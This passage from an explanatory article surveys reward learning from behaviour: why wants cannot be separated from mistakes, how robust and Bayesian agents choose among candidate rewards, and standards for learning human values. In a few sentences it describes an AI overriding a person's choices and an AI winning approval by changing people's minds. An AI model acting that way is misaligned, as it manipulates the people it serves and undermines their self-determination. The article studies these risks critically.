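Most such pairs look contrived, but one is hard to dismiss. The negative of a planner p, written −p, does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, then (−p, −R) fits it too, because the two minus signs cancel. A driver who always takes the quickest route could be a perfect optimiser who wants to save time, or a perfect anti-optimiser who wants to waste time but always picks the route that wastes the least.

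The following pairs all fit the driver who sits out jams. The last column assumes that she really wants to save time.

| Reward | Planner | Best policy for this reward | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Optimal, except that she stays in jams | Motorway, leaving jams | 0 |
| Time saved, plus a large bonus for staying in a jam | Optimal | Motorway, sitting out jams | 1.8 |
| Time wasted | Negative of the planner in the top row | Side streets | 4.2 |
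| Zero everywhere | Returns her policy for any reward | Any | 0 to 4.2 |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest immediate reward | Motorway, sitting out jams | 1.8 |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Side streets | 4.2 |

This ambiguity is worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping. Watching an expert in a second environment helps with shaping because the learner assumes that she plans the same way in both. If the planner is unknown, we can extend every row of the table to fit whatever she does during the roadworks, so watching her there doesn't rule out any of the rows.

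An agent that can't exclude any reward also can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that whatever policy the agent follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible. To see why, take the reward with the widest gap between its best and worst returns, and the negative of that reward. The agent's regrets under these two rewards always add up to that gap, so at least one regret is half the gap or more. For the driver, the gap is 4.2. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between her best route and the side streets has an expected regret of 2.1 whether she wants to save time or waste it, and no policy does better in both cases.

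### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

The obvious reply is that nobody wants to waste time and fails at it every morning. Scientists reject far-fetched theories that fit the data by preferring simpler ones, and a learner could do the same. Mindermann and Armstrong test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Their argument has four steps:

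1. A program for any fitting pair becomes a program for the policy with one more instruction, "apply p to R". So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A program for the policy becomes a program for any of the last three pairs in the table with a few more instructions. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. Changing two signs turns the true pair into its negative, so these two are about equally complex.
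4. The true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones.

They prove the first three steps for programming languages that can express these operations briefly. Some such condition is needed because one could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-symbol name. They support the fourth step only with informal arguments. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that matches our judgement has to encode this effect as a mistake and specify its size for each kind of good, whereas a degenerate pair only has to reproduce the purchases. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

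These arguments show that the true pair is complicated. But the behaviour is complicated too, and the arguments don't show that the pair is more complicated than the behaviour. If a brain contains something like a set of wants and a procedure for pursuing them, the true pair could be the shortest program that produces the person's behaviour. A preference for simplicity would then count against the degenerate pairs.

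A preference for shorter programs still wouldn't count against the negative of the true pair, in which the agent minimises the negated reward. Whether a search for the largest number takes a slightly shorter program than a search for the smallest depends on the arbitrary choice of programming language. A physicist who only wants predictions can accept two theories that predict exactly the same events, but an assistant needs to know which explanation is right because the two call for opposite actions.

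Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong consider measures that also count running time. The pair with the zero reward still scores well, since it takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs in the table. But one could get around this requirement by splitting the possible situations into two groups and using a different degenerate pair for each.

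### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano had raised the same difficulty in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". The problem is "easy" because data and computation are unlimited and the answer doesn't have to be exact, but Christiano still considered it wide open.

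He was interested in how an AI could do better than the people it learns from. If it models a person's behaviour perfectly and acts on the model, it does exactly what she would do. To improve on her, it has to discard some of her behaviour as error. The error model therefore "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", but predictive accuracy, the usual basis for choosing between models, doesn't help to choose it. For example, all six rows of the driver's table predict equally well.

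Even a full understanding of the brain might not separate wants from mistakes. Christiano suspects that, on the most principled account, the brain optimises something like reproductive success, which is not what a person wants an assistant to pursue.

He allows an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, in which people act almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He doubts that the approach extends to designing a city or running a company, where it is much less clear which decisions were mistakes.

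### How much do modest assumptions buy?

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which rewards are plausible. They hope that a small set will be enough.

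One way to find such assumptions is to copy the judgements people already make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together from movements in a simple grid. When several explanations fit, it captures the range that people offer. *From Weights to Words* (2026) found that language models reliably give reasonable explanations when asked to explain a choice in text. They apparently learn the relevant assumptions from human writing. That makes the assumptions easier to obtain, but a model that learns them from people will also learn the errors people share about one another.

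A more theoretical proposal is resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and thought. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends this approach because it ties a person's preferences to how she would act if she were more thoughtful and better informed. Mindermann and Armstrong are sceptical of one version, which treats biases as efficient shortcuts for the environments in which humans evolved. They object that it would be extremely hard to work out in practice and that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

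In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume only that the person is learning, so her average regret per step shrinks towards zero. This rules out the anti-optimiser. An observer who sees only her actions can then find what is best for her. When she faces the same choice repeatedly, the observer assumes that her most recent action is best. If her total regret over T steps is at most f(T), the observer's is then at most 1 + f(T).

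So the assumption is enough for an observer to identify good actions by imitating the learner, but not to learn her reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that every method of inferring the reward function will keep making errors for some learner, because someone who always picks her favourite option doesn't show how she ranks the rest. The assumption also excludes the most interesting cases, such as a driver who sits through every traffic jam for the rest of her life, because she never stops losing time.

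### Learning biases across tasks

A person probably makes similar mistakes in similar tasks, and a learner could use this to work out her planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this on simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the people were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation or planned around it, and some were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. The study also included an optimal person and a noisy version of each type, for a total of twelve simulated people.

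The learner used one neural network as the planner for all tasks. Escaping the impossibility result required a further assumption. In one version, the learner was given the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks, learned the planner from those, and then inferred the rewards for the rest. In another, it was given no rewards, but the researchers assumed that people are close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

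Each method's score was the true reward earned by planning perfectly with the reward it inferred. A second test measured how well each method predicted the person's actions in grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Planner | Share of possible reward, average over all twelve people | Correct predictions for the optimal person |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
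| Starts near-optimal, then adapts | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Adapts without a near-optimal start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The bottom row shows Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem in practice. The learner that made no assumption about what people are like predicted behaviour best but earned almost no reward, so anyone choosing between these methods by their predictions would have picked this one.

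Shah and colleagues had reservations about learning biases because the network planned poorly. When they replaced it with an exact planner that assumed optimality, the inferred reward earned 98.1 per cent for the optimal person, compared with 86.9 per cent for the planner learned from known rewards. Their full results favour learning more than this comparison suggests. For the six people without noise, exact planning averaged 96 per cent and the learned planner 87, although five of those people were biased. For the six noisy people, exact planning averaged only 48 per cent and the learned planner 92. But the comparison is incomplete, because an exact planner that assumed Boltzmann rationality might have done better with noisy people.

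The task was also forgiving. Rohin Shah explained in an interview with Daniel Filan that success depended mainly on finding the square with the highest reward, and a biased person usually still heads for that square. He had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. Real people may also have different biases in different tasks, and a planner learned from one task would then lead to wrong inferences about rewards in another.

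In a few settings, the reward can be treated as known fairly uncontroversially. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game. With the reward fixed, researchers can infer what players believe about their chances from the direction of their serves. Filan mentions a method from economics in which people are paid in lottery tickets. To anyone who wants to win, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, because they double the chance of winning.

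Mistakes can help the learner infer rewards if it knows the bias behind them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so the learner can infer nothing about those rewards from her choice. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the learner can infer which reward is larger.

### Asking, experimenting and looking inside

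Asking the driver is a simpler way to find out whether she means to sit in jams. Formally, this doesn't avoid Christiano's problem, because his table of behaviour already includes everything she would say. Someone still has to make the normative assumption that her answers are mostly sincere and well informed, but most people would accept that more readily than the claim that her driving is optimal. Shah told Filan that he no longer expected demonstrations to supply most of the evidence. An AI asked to plan a city should read about city planning, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person who asked.

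An observer can also intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from their successes and failures, while the observer sees only her choices. Suppose two options succeed 80 and 40 per cent of the time, but she notices only half of the successes. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed 40 and 20 per cent of the time, so an observer who only watches cannot tell the two users apart, however long they watch. In the extreme case, she mistakes every success for a failure and every failure for a success, and so comes to prefer the worse option.

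Experiments can expose some biases. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user abandons it. A user with strong confirmation bias, who reads failures as successes when she is already confident, stays with it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of forced failures separates the two as reliably as one likes, provided that the user starts out confident enough. The test cannot detect a user who misses half of her successes, because she sees failures correctly. It also works only if the observer has already decided which biases are possible. Otherwise, a user might stay with a failing option because she likes it.

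Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can reveal what they want when their behaviour can't. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the better hand. These opposite rewards lead to the same call, but the first algorithm uses the cards and the second uses Bob's manner. Anyone who could read Alice's algorithm and knew what its variables stood for could tell which reward she has, but in a human brain, working out what the variables stand for is a large part of the problem.

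### Imitation without the split

An agent can still copy people. In the driver's table, an agent that plans with the reward of 1 for whatever she does will repeat her behaviour. That reward is useless as an account of what she wants, but acting on it gives a regret of 1.8, the same as her own mistakes do. If the assistant correctly identifies her mistake, the regret falls to zero, but if it adopts the negative of the true pair, the regret rises to 4.2. Where people already perform well enough, there is little reason to risk the higher regret by trying to correct their mistakes.

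Even in new circumstances, predicting what people would do doesn't always require separating their wants from their mistakes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's high tax on new cars, which had varied too little for economists to extrapolate from history. The researchers inferred buyers' preferences and predicted the effects of a lower car tax combined with a higher tax on petrol. The forecast of sales and tax revenue could be right even if buyers make some systematic mistake, as long as they would keep making it. The study also found that most Danes would be better off, but that conclusion depends on which of their choices reflect what they want.

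An AI meant to improve on human decisions must also judge which of them are mistakes, and acting on that judgement raises a further problem. Mindermann and Armstrong show that an agent that can change how a person behaves can earn more of the reward it attributes to her by overriding her choices if she is not fully rational, even if it is right about her reward. They acknowledge that their formalism does not yet account for a person's mental integrity or self-determination.

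## How should an agent act when several rewards still fit?

An agent may still have several candidate rewards after using all the available evidence about what a person wants, and it may have to act before it can find out which is right. Suppose two candidates remain and the agent has a single choice among three actions.

| Action | Reward if candidate 1 is true | Reward if candidate 2 is true | Largest regret |
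|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Most algorithms select one candidate and plan as if it were true. An agent that does this takes A or B, and if it has the wrong candidate, it gets 0 when it could have had 10. C is not the best action under either candidate, but its regret is only 3 under both. (Tossing a coin between A and B gives an expected regret of 5, so randomising doesn't help here.)

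### Minimising the worst-case loss

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, built a general framework for such choices. It starts with feedback, meaning any statement that narrows down the true reward, such as "this expert is within 2 points of optimal" or "she prefers this trajectory to that one". Each statement is compatible with a set of rewards, and the overlap of these sets is the feasible set 𝓡.

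The framework also requires an application, which is what someone wants to do with the reward. An application has a set of options 𝒳 and a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad option x is if r is the true reward. For planning, the options are policies and the loss is regret, possibly in an environment the expert never faced. For predicting how strongly someone prefers one trip to another, the options are numbers and the loss is the prediction error.

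The agent takes the option with the smallest worst-case loss:

min over x in 𝒳 of max over r in 𝓡 of L(r, x).

If the true reward is in 𝓡, the actual loss can't exceed this figure. Abbeel and Ng's method of matching feature totals is a special case.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, had already applied this rule to planning with partly known rewards. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. The first finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a short list of rewards. The second searches all feasible rewards for the one under which that policy has the most regret, and adds it to the list. In the example, if the list contains only candidate 1, the first step chooses A. The search then finds candidate 2, under which A has a regret of 10. With both candidates on the list, the first step chooses C. No feasible reward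 gives C a regret above 3, and the algorithm stops. The search takes the most computation, because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state.

Minimising worst-case regret differs from maximising worst-case return. Suppose every payoff under candidate 2 falls by 8, so that A, B and C are worth −8, 2 and −1. The differences between the actions stay the same, so C still has the smallest worst-case regret. But B now has the best worst-case return, even though it risks a regret of 10. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it penalises a policy only where another policy would have done better. Regret also suits inverse reinforcement learning because behaviour doesn't reveal a constant added to all rewards, so a comparison of worst-case returns can depend on an arbitrary number.

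However, regret depends on the scale of each candidate. If we multiply candidate 2 by 10, C's worst-case regret becomes 30, while B's is still 10. An optimal expert's choices don't reveal the scale, so the learner has to fix it by convention. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli point out that without some limit on the rewards, every policy has infinite worst-case regret, and that it is unclear what bias any particular limit introduces.

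### When is the evidence good enough for the task?

Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the application. In the example it is 3. If a loss of 3 is acceptable for the task, the feedback is sufficient, even though the agent doesn't know which candidate reward is true. If the limit is 1, no choice is guaranteed to stay within it, so someone must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

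The measure depends on the task as well as the evidence. If C gave a reward of 10 under both candidates, the uninformativeness would be zero, even though the agent would know no more about A and B.

An earlier test by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues was all or nothing. It accepted the evidence only if every feasible reward called for the same option. Suppose one action is worth 1 under the first candidate and 0.99 under the second, while another is worth 0 and 1. The candidates disagree about the best action, so the evidence fails the test, yet an agent that always takes the first action loses at most 0.01. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest that an equal mixture of the two actions would be better still, but it would lose 0.5 under the first candidate. The best mixture includes the second action only about 1 per cent of the time.)

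Sometimes the agent has to output a reward, for instance because its planner needs one. Almost all algorithms search for this reward inside the feasible set, but the most robust one may lie outside it. In the example, a reward of 1 for C and 0 for everything else leads to the safest action, although it is not one of the two candidates.

Adding every reward between the candidates to the set helps only in some cases. The halfway reward gives 5 to A, 5 to B and 7 to C, so it also leads to C. But if C gets only 5, as in Lazzati and Metelli's example after rescaling, no reward between the candidates makes C the only best action, and the halfway reward makes all three actions tie. A planner that uses a reward from the set may therefore pick A or B and risk a regret of 10, while one that uses an outside reward favouring C risks a regret of 5.

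The advantage can exceed a factor of two. A planner that picks the zero reward from an optimal expert's feasible set may lose all the available value, while in the same environment a planner that picks a reward under which only the expert's policy is optimal loses none.

### Rob-ReL

No single algorithm carries out this rule for every application. Lazzati and Metelli's Rob-ReL applies it to estimating how much better one policy is than another for a particular person. It accepts demonstrations from nearly optimal experts, comparisons between trajectories and comparisons between policies.

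1. From recordings, estimate how often each policy takes each action in each state. Estimate the dynamics of the environments in which the experts acted.
2. Among the rewards that fit the feedback, find the one that favours the first policy most and the one that favours it least. Call the two differences in return M and m.
3. Return the midpoint, (M + m)/2, as the estimate and (M − m)/2 as its largest possible error.

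In the example, A is 3 better than C under candidate 1 and 7 worse under candidate 2. Rob-ReL would estimate the difference as −2, with a possible error of 5.

Both searches in the second step are convex problems, so they have no false optima to get stuck in. With high probability, the estimate's error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most ε, given on the order of

SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²)

recorded trajectories of each policy, ignoring logarithms. S, A and H again count the states, actions and steps. Learning the dynamics takes up to S times more. The number ξ measures how comfortably at least one reward satisfies all the feedback. It can't exceed the amount of suboptimality that the learner allows the experts, so the guarantee doesn't cover a learner that assumes an expert is exactly optimal.

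Lazzati and Metelli illustrated Rob-ReL with a three-lane road on which an agent passes balls, squares and triangles. A simulated person, Alice, values them at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner had to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. The learner received one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons. Rewards that fit this feedback gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner that used an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

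The actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes both positive and negative numbers. Six pieces of feedback were therefore not enough to show which policy Alice prefers, and someone who saw only the estimate of 0.2 would not have known that. The experiment used the exact policies and dynamics, so it tested how the algorithm handles ambiguity but not limited data.

### Weighing the candidates by probability

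Minimising the worst case gives a far-fetched candidate as much influence as a likely one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead start with a prior, a probability for each reward before any observation, and update it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R).

The behavioural model supplies the first factor on the right. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.22, she is nine times as likely to choose A under candidate 1 as under candidate 2. Seeing her choose A once therefore moves the odds from 50:50 to 90:10. Seeing her choose C would leave them unchanged.

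Ramachandran and Amir proved that, in a fixed environment, the policy with the lowest expected regret is the one that is optimal for the *average* reward under the updated probabilities. Because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, its average return over the candidates is its return under the average reward:

E[J(π; R)] = J(π; E[R]).

A policy's regret is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. Averaged over the candidate rewards, the best achievable return is the same whatever the agent does, so the policy with the lowest average regret is the one with the highest average return. The agent can find it by planning once with the average reward and doesn't have to compare policies under every candidate.

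| Odds of candidates 1 and 2 | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 5 | 5 | 7 | C |
| 90:10 | 9 | 1 | 7 | A |

The agent switches from C to A when the probability of candidate 1 passes 70 per cent. At 90 per cent, A has an expected regret of 1 and C has 3, but A still has a one-in-ten chance of a regret of 10.

The same calculation works in any other environment with known dynamics. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that if the lowest expected regret is zero in every environment considered, the average reward leads to optimal behaviour in all of them.

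*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an objection to averaging: the best policy for the average reward may be inconsistent with the demonstrations. In the example, a person acting optimally would not choose C under either candidate reward. This is a good objection if the aim is to explain her behaviour, but an agent meant to keep regret low has no reason to act as she would. The usual alternative is to plan with the most probable reward. At odds of 51:49, the agent would then choose A, with an expected regret of 4.9, compared with 3 for C.

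Choosing the prior is a deeper difficulty, because observations change the odds only between candidate rewards that predict different behaviour. With jams on one day in five, the driver's true reward and its rival predict the same behaviour, so the odds between them depend only on the prior, however many mornings are observed.

A uniform prior over rewards can favour some policies over others. Suppose one road ends immediately and another leads to a fork with two exits. Each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The road to the fork is then the better choice in about 62 per cent of cases, because an agent that gets there can take the better exit. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli show that the most popular prior produces such biases. They propose priors that make every policy equally likely to be the one the expert demonstrates, and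 derive a formula for the average feasible reward under them. This removes one arbitrary preference, but a designer who knows something about the person should use that knowledge instead.

### Paying to avoid the worst outcomes

An agent can also trade some average return for protection against bad outcomes. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy that maximises

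λ × E[return] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[return].

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 10 per cent. With λ = 1 the agent maximises only the overall average, and with λ = 0 only the CVaR. At odds of 90:10, the worst 10 per cent of cases are those where candidate 2 is true, so A scores 9λ, while C scores 7 whatever λ is. The agent takes A only if λ is above 7/9 (about 0.78).

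Brown and colleagues tested this on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Replacement is expensive, while waiting costs little on average but has a small chance of costing a lot, especially for old machines. An agent that optimized only for the average never replaced anything, while one that optimized only for the worst 1 per cent of cases always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Agents that balanced the two gave up a little average return for much better results in the bad cases.

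The agent must also decide whether to protect its own return or its return relative to the demonstrator's, and both are reasonable forms of caution. In a second test, a demonstrator walked across white cells and avoided red ones, and the agent then had to find its way from a place she had not visited. When it protected its own return, it took a shortcut through a red cell, because the white cells on the longer route might have low rewards too. When it protected its relative return, it avoided red cells altogether. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), which extends the method, explains that protecting relative return makes an agent imitate the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and try to improve on her where it is confident.

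The same probabilities can show whether a policy is safe enough to use. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw many rewards from the updated distribution and compute the policy's regret under each. Their bound is the regret that 95 per cent of the draws don't exceed, plus a margin for the limited number of draws. At odds of 90:10, this gives about 10 for A and 3 for C. At the 85 per cent level it would give 0 for A, because regrets beyond the cut-off don't affect this kind of bound. Brown and colleagues later chose CVaR partly for this reason.

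Brown and Niekum tested their method in 200 random grid worlds where no policy could lose more than 20. After one demonstration, their bound on the loss averaged 0.94 and held in about 98 per cent of trials. Syed and Schapire's theoretical bound was 143, and it would take 23,146 demonstrations to bring it down to 0.94.

They then ranked three driving policies after one demonstration of a car that changed lanes at random but never hit anything. They also computed a worst-case bound, which allows any weights on the features and compares only feature totals.

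| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | Bound from likely rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the right lane, avoids cars | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Changes lanes at random, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound makes the safe policy look the most dangerous. That policy spends its time in different lanes from the demonstrator, and the bound allows for a reward that depends only on lanes. The demonstrator's individual actions make such a reward unlikely, since she kept moving out of the way of cars. Taking the worst case over only the rewards that fit her actions might have ranked the policies better.

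### When to ask before acting

If the agent can ask which candidate is true, a reliable answer guarantees it a reward of 10. At odds of 50:50 it would otherwise expect 7, so the answer is worth up to 3. At 90:10 it would expect 9, so the answer is worth up to 1. If asking lowers its reward by 2, the agent should ask in the first case and act without asking in the second. If it will face the same choice ten times, the answer is worth ten times as much, and it should ask in both cases.

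An unreliable answer may be worth nothing. If it moves the odds only from 50:50 to 60:40, the agent takes C either way.

So the question that removes the most uncertainty isn't always the best one to ask. Arora and Doshi describe a learner that requests demonstrations in the states where it is least sure what the expert would do. This makes sense if the learner needs to know the reward everywhere, but it may ask about states that don't affect the decision. Regan and Boutilier choose questions that should reduce worst-case regret. These take the form "Is the reward for this action at least *b*?", so the person never has to supply a number. In the example, asking "Is A worth at least 5?" settles the choice, and no question about C helps. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, an agent could find near-optimal policies while most of the reward remained imprecise.

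Lazzati and Metelli suggest requesting the feedback whose least helpful answer would still reduce uninformativeness the most. This is cautious, perhaps too cautious. If a person might reply "I don't know" to a question, asking it guarantees no improvement, even if she almost always has an answer.

Brown and Niekum's bound gives a simple rule for when to stop collecting demonstrations. A hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift patients could keep requesting more demonstrations until the bound on its loss is acceptable.

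The person can also make her behaviour more informative. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a human who knows the reward and a robot that doesn't. Both receive the human's reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning. (The robot doesn't adopt her desires as its own. If she wants coffee, it should want her to have coffee.)

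In their example, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. As with A, B and C, two of the options are specialised and the third is a compromise.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25 on average, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each item instead, she loses 0.02 because her items are worth 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 4.1.

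For any θ, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that demonstrations by an expert who ignores the learner are not always the best way to teach.

In one experiment, simulated people steered a robot around a grid before it had to act alone. An expert who ignored the robot went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, while a teacher also visited other rewarding places. Over 500 random rewards, the robot had less regret after learning from the teacher than from the expert, whether the reward had three features or ten. Real people may teach less systematically, and the theory of optimal play assumes that both players can agree on a strategy in advance.

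Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that once the robot can learn nothing more, it should again plan with the average reward. Before then, the average is a poor guide. At odds of 50:50, an agent that considered only the average reward would never give up 2 units of reward for an answer, because it would expect every action to earn the same as before, less the 2. It has to consider that the answer will change what it does.

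### Caution, and the candidates nobody considered

Critics usually object that worst-case choice is too cautious. Even if candidate 1 has a probability of 99 per cent, the worst-case rule selects C, whose expected regret is 3, compared with 0.1 for A. Brown and colleagues mention a robot that avoids any unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava, and a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

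A single implausible candidate can also change the agent's choice. Suppose we add a third candidate, under which A and B are worth 0 and C is worth −100. C's worst-case regret is now 100, and the agent does best to choose almost evenly between A and B, with a worst-case regret of about 4.9. If the third candidate is absurd, the agent has given up a good compromise and gained nothing.

But leaving a candidate out is dangerous if it is the true one. If the agent had considered only the first two, the worst-case rule would have given a regret bound of 3, but the real regret would have been 100. A Bayesian agent has the same problem, because a reward with a prior probability of zero keeps that probability whatever the agent observes.

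The behavioural model can rule out the true reward, just as a designer can. Suppose the person chooses A once. A learner that assumes she is optimal rules out candidate 2, reports an uninformativeness of zero and takes A. If her choice was a slip, the regret is 10. A learner that allows for slips keeps both candidates, reports an uninformativeness of 3 and takes C. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that a stricter behavioural model reduces measurable error but may increase error that can't be measured.

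Brown and Niekum found the same in their gridworld experiments. When demonstrators acted at random a fifth of the time, the bounds stayed accurate as long as the learner assumed a fair amount of noise. When it assumed too little, the bounds were tighter but often fell below the real loss.

A Bayesian agent can include unlikely candidates without letting them dominate, but it then needs an estimate of how unlikely they are. If the first two candidates are equally probable, the agent should choose C when the third has a probability below about 2 per cent, and A or B above that. Few designers could say whether a reward they consider far-fetched has a probability of 1 per cent or 3 per cent.

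## What is good enough when the values are a person's?

An agent can lose a lot of reward if its list of candidate rewards omits the right one, and when the values are a real person's, there may be no right one to include. So far, "good enough" has meant a small regret under the *true* reward. The driver's true reward was a list of five numbers. Nobody has such a list of what a person values in every situation an AI could bring about, so nobody can measure the AI's true regret.

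### Values without a true reward

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof that behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes, has proposed building a person's utility function from her own judgements. (Unlike a reward function, a utility function can assign a number to a whole history of the world.) In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an interview about the proposal, he describes human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He considers the first three problems relatively easy. For example, an AI can weigh contradictory wishes against each other, because few of them are exact opposites.

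The fourth is harder. Suppose an elected leader starts to act in authoritarian ways. A voter may believe that people should resist tyranny, and also that they should put up with bad governments until the next election. The new situation resembles both cases, so she may have no preference about it until she decides which it resembles more. If she has none yet, observing her for longer can't reveal one.

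In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Rohin Shah suggests keeping the idea of a true utility function by ranking every sequence of actions and choosing a function under which the best sequence is optimal. Such a function exists if the ranking does. Another participant objected that the ranking would take many difficult judgement calls, with no independent standard to show which were mistakes. The objection seems right, but it doesn't imply that all outcomes are equally good. People who can't say which of two pleasant futures is better can still agree that both are better than extinction.

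### Four standards

The easiest standard to test is that observers can't tell the AI's behaviour from a person's. For a group, the test could be whether the AI would pass as a member. This standard doesn't need a true reward, but an AI that meets it will copy human faults. If someone keeps buying sweets out of habit when she doesn't want them, the AI will buy them too. The standard also gives no guidance about actions that no person has ever been able to take.

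Paul Christiano offers a different standard in *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*. Where people's preferences are inconsistent or underdetermined, he would be happy with a system that does at least as well as a human and makes changes that people would reliably recognise as improvements. By this standard, the AI could stop buying the sweets. But someone has to measure how well the AI and the person do, which is easy for booking appointments and much harder for raising a child.

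The person's own approval could serve as the measure. Christiano considers a demanding version, in which an action is valuable to the extent that the person would judge it valuable after extensive deliberation. In simpler versions, an AI can win approval by changing the person's mind instead of serving her better. Armstrong warns that even asking a question can create a preference. Approval can also be too hard to get, because people tend to reject an account of their "true preferences" when a machine presents it.

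Armstrong's own standard is adequacy, which means that an outcome avoids disaster and is clearly better than the result of maximising a random utility function. Adequate outcomes can differ greatly from each other and from the ideal. He expects any utility function that an AI could actually compute to be far from the idealised one by many formal measures, but he also expects the resulting world to score highly under the idealised function. This is possible for the same reason that a reward can be far from the true reward in STARC distance and still have an optimal policy that does well under the true reward.

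Armstrong's main argument concerns disasters that people would easily recognise. One example is an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful and people prefer to avoid pain. We can see that almost everyone would reject such a world, so a highly intelligent AI should see it too. Armstrong adds that such arguments need care, and this one depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is to approximate the idealised utility function, the AI's intelligence helps it notice the error. If engineers compute an approximation first and install it as a fixed goal, the AI may understand that people dread loneliness but have no reason to act on that knowledge.

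Adequacy is a low standard in one respect, and the main difficulty in meeting it is avoiding disaster. A random utility function would almost certainly give no weight to people, so nearly any future with tolerable lives would be better than one that maximizes it.

### How fragile is value?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that even a nearly complete account of human values could lead to disaster. His argument has four premises: human value has many parts, losing one part can ruin the outcome, a strong optimiser will not preserve what its goal omits, and the missing part will not reappear by itself.

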